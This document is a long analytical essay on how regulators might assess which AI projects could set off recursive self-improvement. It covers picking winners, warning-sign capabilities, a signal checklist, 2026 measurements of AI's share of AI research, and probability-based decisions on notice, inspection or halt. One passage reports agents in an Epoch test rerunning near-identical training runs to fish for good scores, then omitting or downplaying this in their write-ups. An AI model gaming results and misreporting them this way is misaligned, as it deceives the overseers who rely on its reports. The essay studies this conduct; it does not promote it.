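The second survey also shows how much the first one missed. At least 70 projects had been active in 2017, so Baum had found about 64 per cent of them. He had said that his total was a lower bound. The 2020 survey includes a guess that about six more projects were still undetected.

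### How well other professionals pick winners

Venture investors make this kind of judgement for a living, and an average firm considers about 200 companies for every four it backs. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) compared the scores one successful firm gave its investments at the outset with how those investments turned out, and found essentially no relationship. They argue that nobody can know whether a new technology or business model will work until someone has invested in it. Their best-known example is Google, which in 1999 was a new company claiming to have a better search engine. Two venture firms invested $12.5 million each, and by 2005 one of the stakes was worth more than $4 billion.

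Some investors may be better at this than others, but early success may not show which ones. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson found in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* that each additional stock-market listing among a firm's first ten investments predicted a listing rate up to 8 per cent higher among its later investments. The effect faded with time. Early success came largely from investing in the right places at the right moment, which the firms could not reliably do again. Likewise, an assessor who picked out OpenAI in 2017 may have succeeded only because deep learning was a good field to be watching that year.

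Grant reviewers seem to do a little better. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, matched reviewers' scores to results for more than 130,000 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 19 per cent fewer high-impact publications. The effect is real but small for anyone trying to find the single project that changes a field. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016), in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the top fifth and found that scores within that group were a poor guide to productivity.

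Reviewers also disagree with one another. In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different applications.

The venture and grant scores come from projects that had already passed a selection, so these results probably understate what early judgement can do. Investors and reviewers may be good at rejecting hopeless proposals, but nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have done with the money. For AI projects, this suggests that an assessor can reasonably cut a long list to a short one, but should put little trust in the order of the short list. Investors can also learn from the companies they see succeed and fail every year, whereas assessors of AI projects have never seen an intelligence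 explosion.

### Canaries

Instead of judging projects, an assessor could watch for capabilities that tend to open the way to others. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, worked out a method for choosing them, and named these capabilities after the birds that warned miners of bad air:

1. Choose an event to be warned about, and ask experts from several fields what AI would need before it could happen.
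2. Have the experts draw a map with an arrow from each capability to every other capability that it would help to unlock.
3. Pick as canaries the capabilities with the most outgoing arrows, or those that block the only route to something important.

As an illustration, they applied it to AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental work that most jobs require. They based the map on limitations of machine learning that 25 experts had named in interviews, but they drew it themselves, which they said made it "far from definitive". The map gave three candidates. The first was variable binding, the ability to break an input into its parts and attach symbols to them. The second was flexible memory, which would let a system store what it learns and revise it later. The third was the ability to reason about things that a picture doesn't show, such as a person's intentions.

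For example, a system needs flexible memory, which lets it store and correct old information, before it can learn continuously, keep up with changing data, or carry out a plan whose reward comes long after the action. One advance in memory could therefore make several others possible.

Since 2021, language models have become good at grammar, reading comprehension and mathematical reasoning, all of which were on the experts' list of limitations. The map made grammar and mathematics depend on variable binding. Developers made these gains mostly by training larger models on more data, and later by rewarding correct answers, and nobody announced that they had solved variable binding first. The models may have learned it along the way, in which case nobody noticed the warning sign. Long-term memory has held up better as a warning sign. At the start of 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch to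 Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* still reported no obvious progress on it, and suggested that a fast route to AGI would need a breakthrough in continuous learning.

The larger problem for sorting projects is that Cremer and Whittlestone chose AI that can do most people's jobs as their event, and that is what Alder sells. The experts' list included the automatic design of neural networks, which is much closer to the loop, but it did not make the shortlist. An assessor could repeat the method with "AI takes over most AI research" as the event. Even then, the canaries would be warning signs for the whole field, not for any one company.

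The 2025 essay has a similar weakness, which its author acknowledged. He thought the most important question was probably how much AI was speeding up AI research, but doubted that anyone outside the leading laboratories could find out. He therefore gave the public indirect signs to watch, such as agents that can pursue a goal for hours, adoption beyond enthusiasts, rising spending on data centres, and about one fundamental breakthrough a year. Agents and data centres have since grown much as his fast scenario required, but they would also have grown if there had been only Alders.

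### Why no event has served as an alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that signs like these would never settle the matter. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. The smoke prompted 75 per cent of the students who were alone to act, but only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. People leave when the alarm rings because they know everyone else has heard it too, so nobody will look foolish.

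Yudkowsky said that there would only ever be ambiguous signs that AGI was close. One reason is that a breakthrough can feel as far off when it is two years away as when it is fifty. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he started one in 1942. People who knew less than Wright or Fermi would have had even less warning.

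His other reason is that every achievement has two possible explanations. If a computer does something that seemed to require general intelligence, either AI has come further than people thought or the task was easier than they thought. The first impressive tasks that computers master will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, researchers learned more about chess than about how close AGI was.

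Events so far support this. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists feats that people once proposed as signs that AGI was close: winning at chess and Go, passing the Turing test, making art and driving cars. AI has now done all of these, but none led to general agreement that AGI was imminent. The page suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could serve as an alarm if everyone had agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, and people still disagreed about whether AGI was close.

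Yudkowsky was less accurate when he predicted that, until it was too late, people would fear looking stupid if they called AGI imminent. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of researchers, signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The subject had become respectable within a few months, without any agreed alarm. His essay allows for a change of mood shortly before the end, so he could reply that the end is near, but this allowance makes his prediction hard to test.

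A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that people also respond to fire alarms because they have practised doing so since childhood. Regulators could similarly decide in advance how to respond to a particular fact, even one that only suggests danger.

### A ranked checklist

These signals work best in combination. Suppose an assessor had warned only about companies with large computing power, fast and cheap tests, and output that goes back into their own AI research. EURISKO and Cyc would have failed on computing power, and the Fifth Generation project on testing. OpenAI would have failed in 2018 but passed in about 2021, when its models began to write useful code. The rule would have produced no false positives among the four and given several years' warning about the one that mattered. But a rule that fits four cases is easy to find once their results are known. A more basic limit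 is that a proposal can show that a loop is likely to exist, but not whether it will amplify. Alder, for example, would also pass, because it too uses its system to build the next version.

In the table, a strong signal should change an assessor's mind, a weak one should prompt a small adjustment, and a misleading one is more likely to move the assessment in the wrong direction than the right one. The top signal ranks first more because of the mechanism behind it than because of its record, since an assessor using it in 2018 would have missed GPT. All the signals apply to the company as a whole, and an assessor should recheck them whenever the company's systems learn to do a new kind of work.

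| Rank | Signal | Mark | Why | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output goes back into AI research | Strong | There is no loop without it | Who uses the output, and does their work improve the next version? |
| 2 | Large computing power | Strong, mainly when absent | Hard to fake, and size picked out OpenAI and DeepMind | How many large experiments can the company run in a month? |
| 3 | Fast, cheap tests | Weak | GPT had them, but so did EURISKO | Do ideas that pass the test also improve the full-sized system? |
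| 4 | Staff who have trained leading models | Weak | Would have pointed to Anthropic, but also to many ordinary start-ups | Who works there full time? |
| 5 | Broad range of tasks | Weak | Cyc was broad, and the first GPT was not | How does the system do on tasks that the assessor chooses? |
| 6 | Stated aim of AGI or self-improvement | Weak | True of OpenAI and DeepMind, and of 70 others | Where does the money go? |
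| 7 | Secrecy | Misleading | Most companies are secretive, and OpenAI published its first GPT | What would a rival gain from knowing? |
| 8 | A system that can modify itself | Misleading | EURISKO could, and the first GPT could not | Did earlier changes make later ones better? |

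## Measuring how much AI contributes to AI research

Once a company's systems take part in AI research, the company has records of how much of the code AI wrote, how often a person had to step in, and how fast the models improved. No proposal can contain such records. Three large laboratories published figures of this kind between June and October 2026, and outside groups have run their own tests. Some results suggest that AI now does most of the research work, while others suggest that it has not changed the pace of research.

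These measurements conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different parts of the self-improvement loop. A line of code contributes to self-improvement only if it serves an experiment, the experiment finds an improvement, and the improvement goes into a model that is better at research. An assessor can learn more from measurements taken later in this chain.

### Code written by AI

Code is the easiest contribution to count. Claude wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's code in May 2026 and over 90 per cent in September, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The multiple for the second quarter was 8, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) called that "almost certainly an overstatement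 of the true productivity gain". Unless Anthropic's research also sped up more than fivefold between those quarters, the volume of code is a poor guide to the speed of research.

Some of this code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned an engineer to those errors for four years, so the fixes did not save it four years of research.

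OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. These figures measure how much AI was used, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that spends them finding an improvement.

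### How AI could write 90 per cent of the code and change little

A hypothetical laboratory needs 100 days, on average, to find an improvement and put it into its main model. Its staff spend 20 days writing code, 20 choosing experiments and interpreting the results, 10 fitting the change into the main model, and 50 waiting for experiments to run. If AI does 90 per cent of the coding almost instantly, coding takes 2 days instead of 20, the whole cycle takes 82, and research goes 1.22 times as fast. If AI did all the coding, research would still go only 1.25 times as fast.

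This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up one part of a process:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that the part used to take, and s is how many times faster it has become. With p at 0.2 and s at 10, the result is 1.22. The laboratory can't double its pace through better coding, because the other work takes 80 days. If people have to read what the AI writes and this takes 8 days, the cycle lengthens to 90 days and the gain falls to 1.11. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude produces it.

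The example exaggerates in one respect, because better coding can shorten the other steps too. OpenAI's staff say agents are especially good at finding faults in the company's research infrastructure. Attendance fell in 2026 at sessions that several teams held to help colleagues with their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. In August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI had also acquired many more chips, so AI can't be the only cause.

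OpenAI warned that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' effort. In the imaginary laboratory, waiting for experiments took half the cycle before AI took over the coding, and it now takes 61 per cent. Further gains must come mainly from running experiments faster or choosing better ones.

### Research work that AI leads

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of the work AI directs, as well as how much it writes. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories report how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how they allocate their computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate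 relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Claude could reach a 26 per cent share by taking over 26 of every 100 projects from people, which would free their time for something else, or by adding 35 small projects to the 100 that people still lead. The added projects would leave people as busy as before, and may be ones that nobody had thought worth doing.

In 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and said that month that it had succeeded. By its definition, an intern is a system that does clearly specified research jobs while people direct it, and some of those jobs would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. In the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the system's successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

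OpenAI sorted the agents' work using a classification from Epoch AI, which _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (Ho, 2026) proposed as a way to track the automation of research. The classification divides research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more in every category in August than in January, especially technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal part of their output.

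Anthropic ran a small test of Claude's planning, using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the person or the model had made the better choice. It preferred the choice of Anthropic's best model 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Since Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, the 64 per cent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise is more informative, because every model faced the same moments.

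### Agents that run a whole project

AI agents can now easily beat people on projects with a fixed goal and a clear score. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

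The same month, Anthropic gave a team of agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own result and the better result from training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. An improvement that doesn't transfer adds nothing to the next model, so the project's operational closure may have been close to zero despite its success.

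*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task that Epoch AI set in October 2026. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the published method, self-distillation policy optimisation, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper on this method. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.

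On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared results after similar amounts of training time and excluded improvements that broke the rules, Sol's figure fell to 15 per cent. Most of Sol's idea also seemed to come from older methods. In Owen's full report (2026), Fable 5's figure was 2 per cent, which amounts to no improvement.

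Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 noted privately that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. In a laboratory, someone would have to check every such result, which would use up some of the time the agents had saved.

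Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the paper in their training data. Astra partly rebuilt the published method and got the highest score, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several bad results. Both models had trouble implementing a method they had probably been trained on, so better ideas alone would not have been enough.

Epoch's comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because Epoch chose a human method it knew had worked. Most human teams that try to invent a training method also fail, and nobody publishes those attempts. Epoch also tested the agents on only one problem. The test is good evidence that these agents can't yet be relied on to make such discoveries alone, but weaker evidence that they are worse than a typical researcher.

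In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions on which nobody had yet published, so that the agents could not simply reproduce known answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions themselves rejected both results. Measuring AI's contribution by the amount of code written or tasks completed would have counted both projects as fully automated.

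Results from later in the autumn look similar:

- **Epoch's own work.** Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of the tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects. The best models scored 65 per cent in October. By November, according to Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, but none of six recent models met the standard for an employee on any task.
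- **FrontierML.** This test, which Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported on 19 November, has 25 machine-learning research challenges. Agents get 12 hours and powerful Nvidia chips, and have to devise their own experiments and ways of measuring success. All five models fell below the target.

An assessor should not rely on any of these failures for long. The top score Epoch recorded on its own work rose by 17 points in a month. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the evaluation group METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

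### The overall pace of progress

If AI is helping AI research, models should be improving faster than before. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not significantly sped up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

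Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International published the interview on 29 November as *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements may be true, because AI can be a major factor in progress that is no faster than before. This happens if research has become harder and AI is making up the difference, as is the case with Alder. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind, or have used "recursive self-improvement" loosely, to cover any help from AI. The October report deserves more weight as evidence about pace because it gave a measurement rather than an opinion.

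The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The evaluators saw internal test results, staffing figures and data on training compute, and interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic had previously offered much thinner evidence. Early in 2026, its case that Claude could not easily replace entry-level researchers depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

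METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By the compression criterion, that is about two years of progress in one year.

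Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the 1.4 figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI raised the pace by about two thirds. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

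Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep information from rival developers. In August, Anthropic publicly reported a considerable speed-up from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was only just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

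A doubled pace does not show that the loop amplifies, because Burtsev's R does not depend on pace. But METR's finding makes it much harder to argue that AI's help gets lost before it reaches the models, at least on tasks with clear answers.

### Why the measures disagree

The figures from Anthropic alone range from 26 per cent to 45-fold, partly because they use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its pace in a period when staff already used AI, whereas the company's "factor of 2" is relative to having no AI.

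The figures also cover different shares of the research work. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while METR found that the pace of research had about doubled. Both could be right. If people's own work takes up two thirds of the research cycle and waiting for experiments takes up the rest, then by Amdahl's law, making people's work four times as fast makes the whole cycle twice as fast.

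In outside tests, agents usually work alone, while laboratories pair them with experts who reject bad ideas early. An agent that fails Epoch's test could therefore still double the output of a good team. Also, an improvement that agents find in August may not show up in a model's scores until the winter.

| Measure | Recent figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Over 90% at Anthropic, September 2026 | Whether the code served a useful experiment |
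| Running time of agents | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday at OpenAI, August 2026 | Whether the agents achieved anything |
| Work that AI leads | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | How much the work mattered |
| Whole projects by agents | 15% and 2% of the human gain in Epoch's test, October 2026 | Human help, and testing at full scale |
| Overall pace | About 2× at Anthropic, no significant change at Google DeepMind, October 2026 | The cause, and how much harder research has become |
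| Improvements that reach the next model | None published | – |

### Four scenarios that look alike at first

Even good data might not settle where the automation of research is heading. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, reported on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Researchers from AI companies, universities, government and civil society kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would go. The organisers sorted these into four scenarios. They also listed indicators, without assigning them to scenarios. Matching the two gives roughly this:

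| Scenario | What happens | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more and more of the research, and multiplies its speed by 1.2 at first, then by 10, 100 and 1,000 | AI starts to set research directions, and progress keeps speeding up without extra chips |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to sustain the process | AI leads more of the work while progress slows |
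| Amdahl's law | AI takes over some tasks, and the others hold back the pace | People keep the same tasks for years, and these fill more of their time |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | People keep moving into tasks that did not exist before |

The 2026 figures fit more than one row of the table. OpenAI's agents do almost no high-level planning, which is consistent with both Amdahl's law and the early stage of an intelligence explosion. The doubled pace at Anthropic could be the start of an explosion or a fizzle whose results have not yet run out.

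The workshop's main finding was that people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can each explain away the other's evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, the slow-progress side saw a sign of limited intelligence, while the fast-progress side blamed bad software that somebody would soon fix. When AI takes over more tasks, the fast-progress side expects those tasks to help automate the rest. The slow-progress side replies that AI has taken over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and will soon run out of them.

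Toner and colleagues suggested watching how quickly AI progresses through four increasingly difficult kinds of research work: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. The time between the earlier steps might give some warning about strategy, where evidence may appear only shortly before full automation. When they wrote, they knew of no tests for ideas or strategy. Epoch's test and FrontierML now partly cover ideas. The results suggest that agents are reliable at engineering, good at experiments with a clear score, and unreliable at original ideas.

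They considered three indicators both feasible and especially valuable: the length of the tasks AI can complete, the rate at which training methods improve, and the impressions of researchers inside the companies. Changes in hiring may come too late to be useful, because if progress is fast, a company could still be employing researchers it no longer relies on.

### Milestones that researchers named in advance

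Assessors can reduce the risk that evidence will be explained away by asking people beforehand what would change their minds. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger put this question to 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, in interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They had invited 182, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

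Seventeen of the researchers described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up their work, then handles parts of projects by itself, and finally runs complete research cycles. Most of those at leading companies thought steady improvement would be enough to get there, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough. The company researchers see unreleased models, but their employers also profit from high expectations. Some of the academics said talk of an intelligence explosion could damage a career in their field.

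Twenty-two interviews included milestones or evidence that would change the person's view. More than a year later, the main ones that an assessor can check stand as follows:

| Milestone | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Top results in mathematics and programming contests | Reached in 2025, about when the interviews took place |
| Discovery of a new algorithm | Reached, with DiscoPOP as an early example |
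| 10,000 lines of correct code | Probably reached, judging by how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes |
| Tasks that take a person 40 hours | Probably reached, but hard to confirm |
| Good judgement of research ideas in unfamiliar areas | Unclear, with some progress on choosing the next step |
| A new approach to post-training (the stages after pretraining) that works on a large model | Not reached in outside tests |
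| A tenfold gain in researchers' productivity | Not reached |

The 40-hour milestone shows that AI can exceed the range of a test just when the measurement is needed. One researcher at a leading company said of the milestone that he could "put it on a calendar", because the length of task that AI can complete was doubling about every four months. In the spring of 2026, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. If the trend continued, models passed 40 hours in about September.

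The milestones that AI has reached mostly involve carrying out work with a clear standard of success, while those still open concern the choice of ideas and the total effect on research. Fifteen of the interviewees had similarly distinguished having ideas from executing them, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two said more precisely that AI can produce plenty of ideas but has trouble telling the good ones from the bad. The agents in Epoch's test had this trouble, writing up useless methods as successes.

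### Measuring what reaches the next model

The most informative single measurement would be how much a new model increases the number of improvements that go into its successor, with staff and chips held constant. To measure this, a laboratory could randomly divide its research teams into two groups with equal resources, then give one group the newest model and the other the previous one. After three months, it would count only the improvements that had survived full-scale testing and gone into the next model. It would then repeat the experiment with the next generation.

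Each model would take part twice, first as the newer one and then as the older one. This makes it possible to separate AI's help from the rising difficulty of research. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Gain in training efficiency, first round | Gain in training efficiency, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with model A | 10% | 8% |
| Teams with model B, its successor | – | 9% |

Model A's teams had the same tools in both rounds but gained a fifth less in the second, so research had become harder. Model B's teams gained more than model A's in the second round, but less than model A's had in the first. Model B's extra help only partly made up for the extra difficulty, and R is about 0.5. If model B's teams had gained 11 per cent instead, R would be about 1.4 and the loop would amplify.

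One round would not be enough to distinguish these cases. A few large improvements may account for most of the gain, so luck could easily produce a difference of two percentage points. Teams also talk to each other, which would spread ideas from the newer model to the group without it. The experiment would also hold back half of the teams, which would have to work with an outdated model while rivals used their best.

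Only the laboratories can run this experiment, since nobody else has their unreleased models or knows which changes went into them. Outside evaluators would need to fix the counting method in advance and check the results, because a laboratory could be tempted to choose whichever count suited it. A company can give outsiders this kind of access, as Anthropic did during METR's weeks there, and Anthropic says it plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company. Anthropic could also publish the result without the redactions METR had to accept, because three percentages would not reveal its methods to competitors.

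## Turning weak evidence into a probability and a decision

No laboratory has yet published a measurement of how much its AI contributes to building its next model. Until one does, assessors must rely on business plans, figures that companies choose to release, and a few outside tests. How much this evidence should change their probability estimates depends on how rare projects with Singularity potential are.

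The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 2 of 200 AI projects have Singularity potential, and that a regulator has a test that catches 80 per cent of such projects but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. On average, the test flags 1.6 of the 2 projects with that potential and 19.8 of the other 198, for a total of 21.4. Only 7.5 per cent of the flagged projects (1.6 out of 21.4) therefore have Singularity potential. The test is fairly accurate, but projects without that potential are so much more common that they make up most of those flagged.

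The likelihood ratio gives the same answer with less work. It is how many times more probable a signal is if the project has Singularity potential than if it has not, which here is 80 per cent divided by 10 per cent, or 8. The regulator multiplies the starting odds by this number:

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One flag | 8 to 99 | 7.5% |
| Two independent flags | 64 to 99 | 39% |
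| Three independent flags | 512 to 99 | 84% |

A pass also changes the probability that a project could set off a Singularity. The test passes 20 per cent of the projects that could and 90 per cent of those that couldn't, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.22 and lowers the probability from 1 per cent to about 0.22 per cent.

### Why a second signal usually adds less

Two flags raise the probability to 39 per cent only if they are independent, meaning that a harmless project with one flag is no more likely than any other harmless project to have the second. Signals about AI projects are rarely independent, because money produces several at once. A company that raises a billion dollars can both rent many chips and hire people who have trained leading models.

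Suppose that 90 per cent of the real projects with the first flag also have the second, but so do 40 per cent of the harmless ones. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of only 2.25, and the probability rises from 7.5 to 15 per cent instead of 39.

Famous backers are an extreme case of evidence that isn't independent. Dean reported that more than 200 individuals had invested in Discovery Loop's seed round, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. They were all judging the same founders and plan, and many presumably knew who else was investing. An assessor who counted them as 200 independent signals would end up nearly certain, even if each signal were weak.

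Nobody knows the true likelihood ratios, because no project has set off an intelligence explosion. The 2020 survey of AGI projects offers a rough substitute. Both of the surveyed projects that train leading models today were large, as were 2 of the other 70, which gives a likelihood ratio of 35. But if only half of such projects were large, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both of these were, and the ratio would be about 18. Training a leading model is also not the same as having Singularity potential. It would be safer to treat size as a strong signal without relying on the exact ratio.

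### Choosing the starting probability

The 1 per cent in the example came from dividing 2 by 200, so it depends on what the regulator counts as a project. If the list included every spam filter and shopping recommender, it might have 20,000 entries, and the same two projects would make up 0.01 per cent. The regulator can use either list as long as it doesn't count the same signal twice. If all 200 projects are on the list because they do AI research, the fact that one of them does AI research is no further evidence.

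The larger disagreement is over which past cases to compare AI with. Comparing it with past technologies suggests a low starting probability, since sudden jumps are rare and Hanson counts only three innovations that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky argues that modest changes to the human brain had enormous consequences, so a comparison with human evolution suggests a higher probability. Both comparisons are partly apt, because AI is a technology that companies develop and sell, but it may also change the intelligence that develops it.

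Muehlhauser called this kind of argument "reference class tennis" and wanted to combine the two comparisons as rival models instead of choosing between them. Suppose a typical project on the list has a 0.01 per cent chance of having Singularity potential under the technology model and a 5 per cent chance under the evolution model. An assessor who gives the technology model 80 per cent of the weight and the evolution model 20 per cent gets 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 5, or about 1 per cent.

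Nearly all of that 1 per cent comes from the evolution model, which she trusts less. If she raised her trust in the technology model to 90 per cent, the result would fall only to 0.5 per cent. To get close to zero, a sceptic therefore has to be almost certain that the evolution comparison is worthless, not just show that past technologies are the better comparison.

New evidence should also change how much she trusts each model. Suppose the technology model had given a 10 per cent chance that a leading laboratory would double its pace by 2026, and the evolution model 30 per cent. After METR's finding that Anthropic probably had doubled its pace, her trust in the two models should shift from 80:20 to about 57:43, which raises the starting probability to about 2 per cent. She should then avoid counting the same finding again at full strength when she assesses Anthropic.

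Some people would start much lower. Miller told Muehlhauser that Hanson considers an intelligence explosion very improbable, and Thorstad thinks nobody has justified the growth assumptions behind it. No evidence can raise a starting probability of zero, but four independent signals with likelihood ratios of 8 would raise a probability of one in a million to 0.4 per cent. A sceptic who thinks the probability is very low but not zero should therefore be able to name observations that would change his mind.

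At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027, according to *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026). This forecast covers the whole field, so an assessor still has to divide it among projects. If there is a 50 per cent chance that one of 200 projects starts an explosion, each project's chance is 0.25 per cent if all are equally likely to do it, but 10 per cent if only five could and those five are equally likely. The group made its estimate in response to recent progress in automating AI research, so anyone who starts from its forecast has already used much of the evidence that the laboratories published in 2026.

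### Notice, inspection or halt

A probability does not settle what to do. The basic rule is to act when the probability, multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid, exceeds the cost of acting. Suppose that acting against a project with Singularity potential avoids a loss of 1,000 units on average, allowing for the chance that the project never realises its potential. A regulator might then have three measures to choose from:

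| Measure | Cost | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: the company reports what it is doing | 1 | 0.1% |
| Inspection: outside evaluators examine the research | 30 | 3% |
| Halt: the company stops the project | 400 | 40% |

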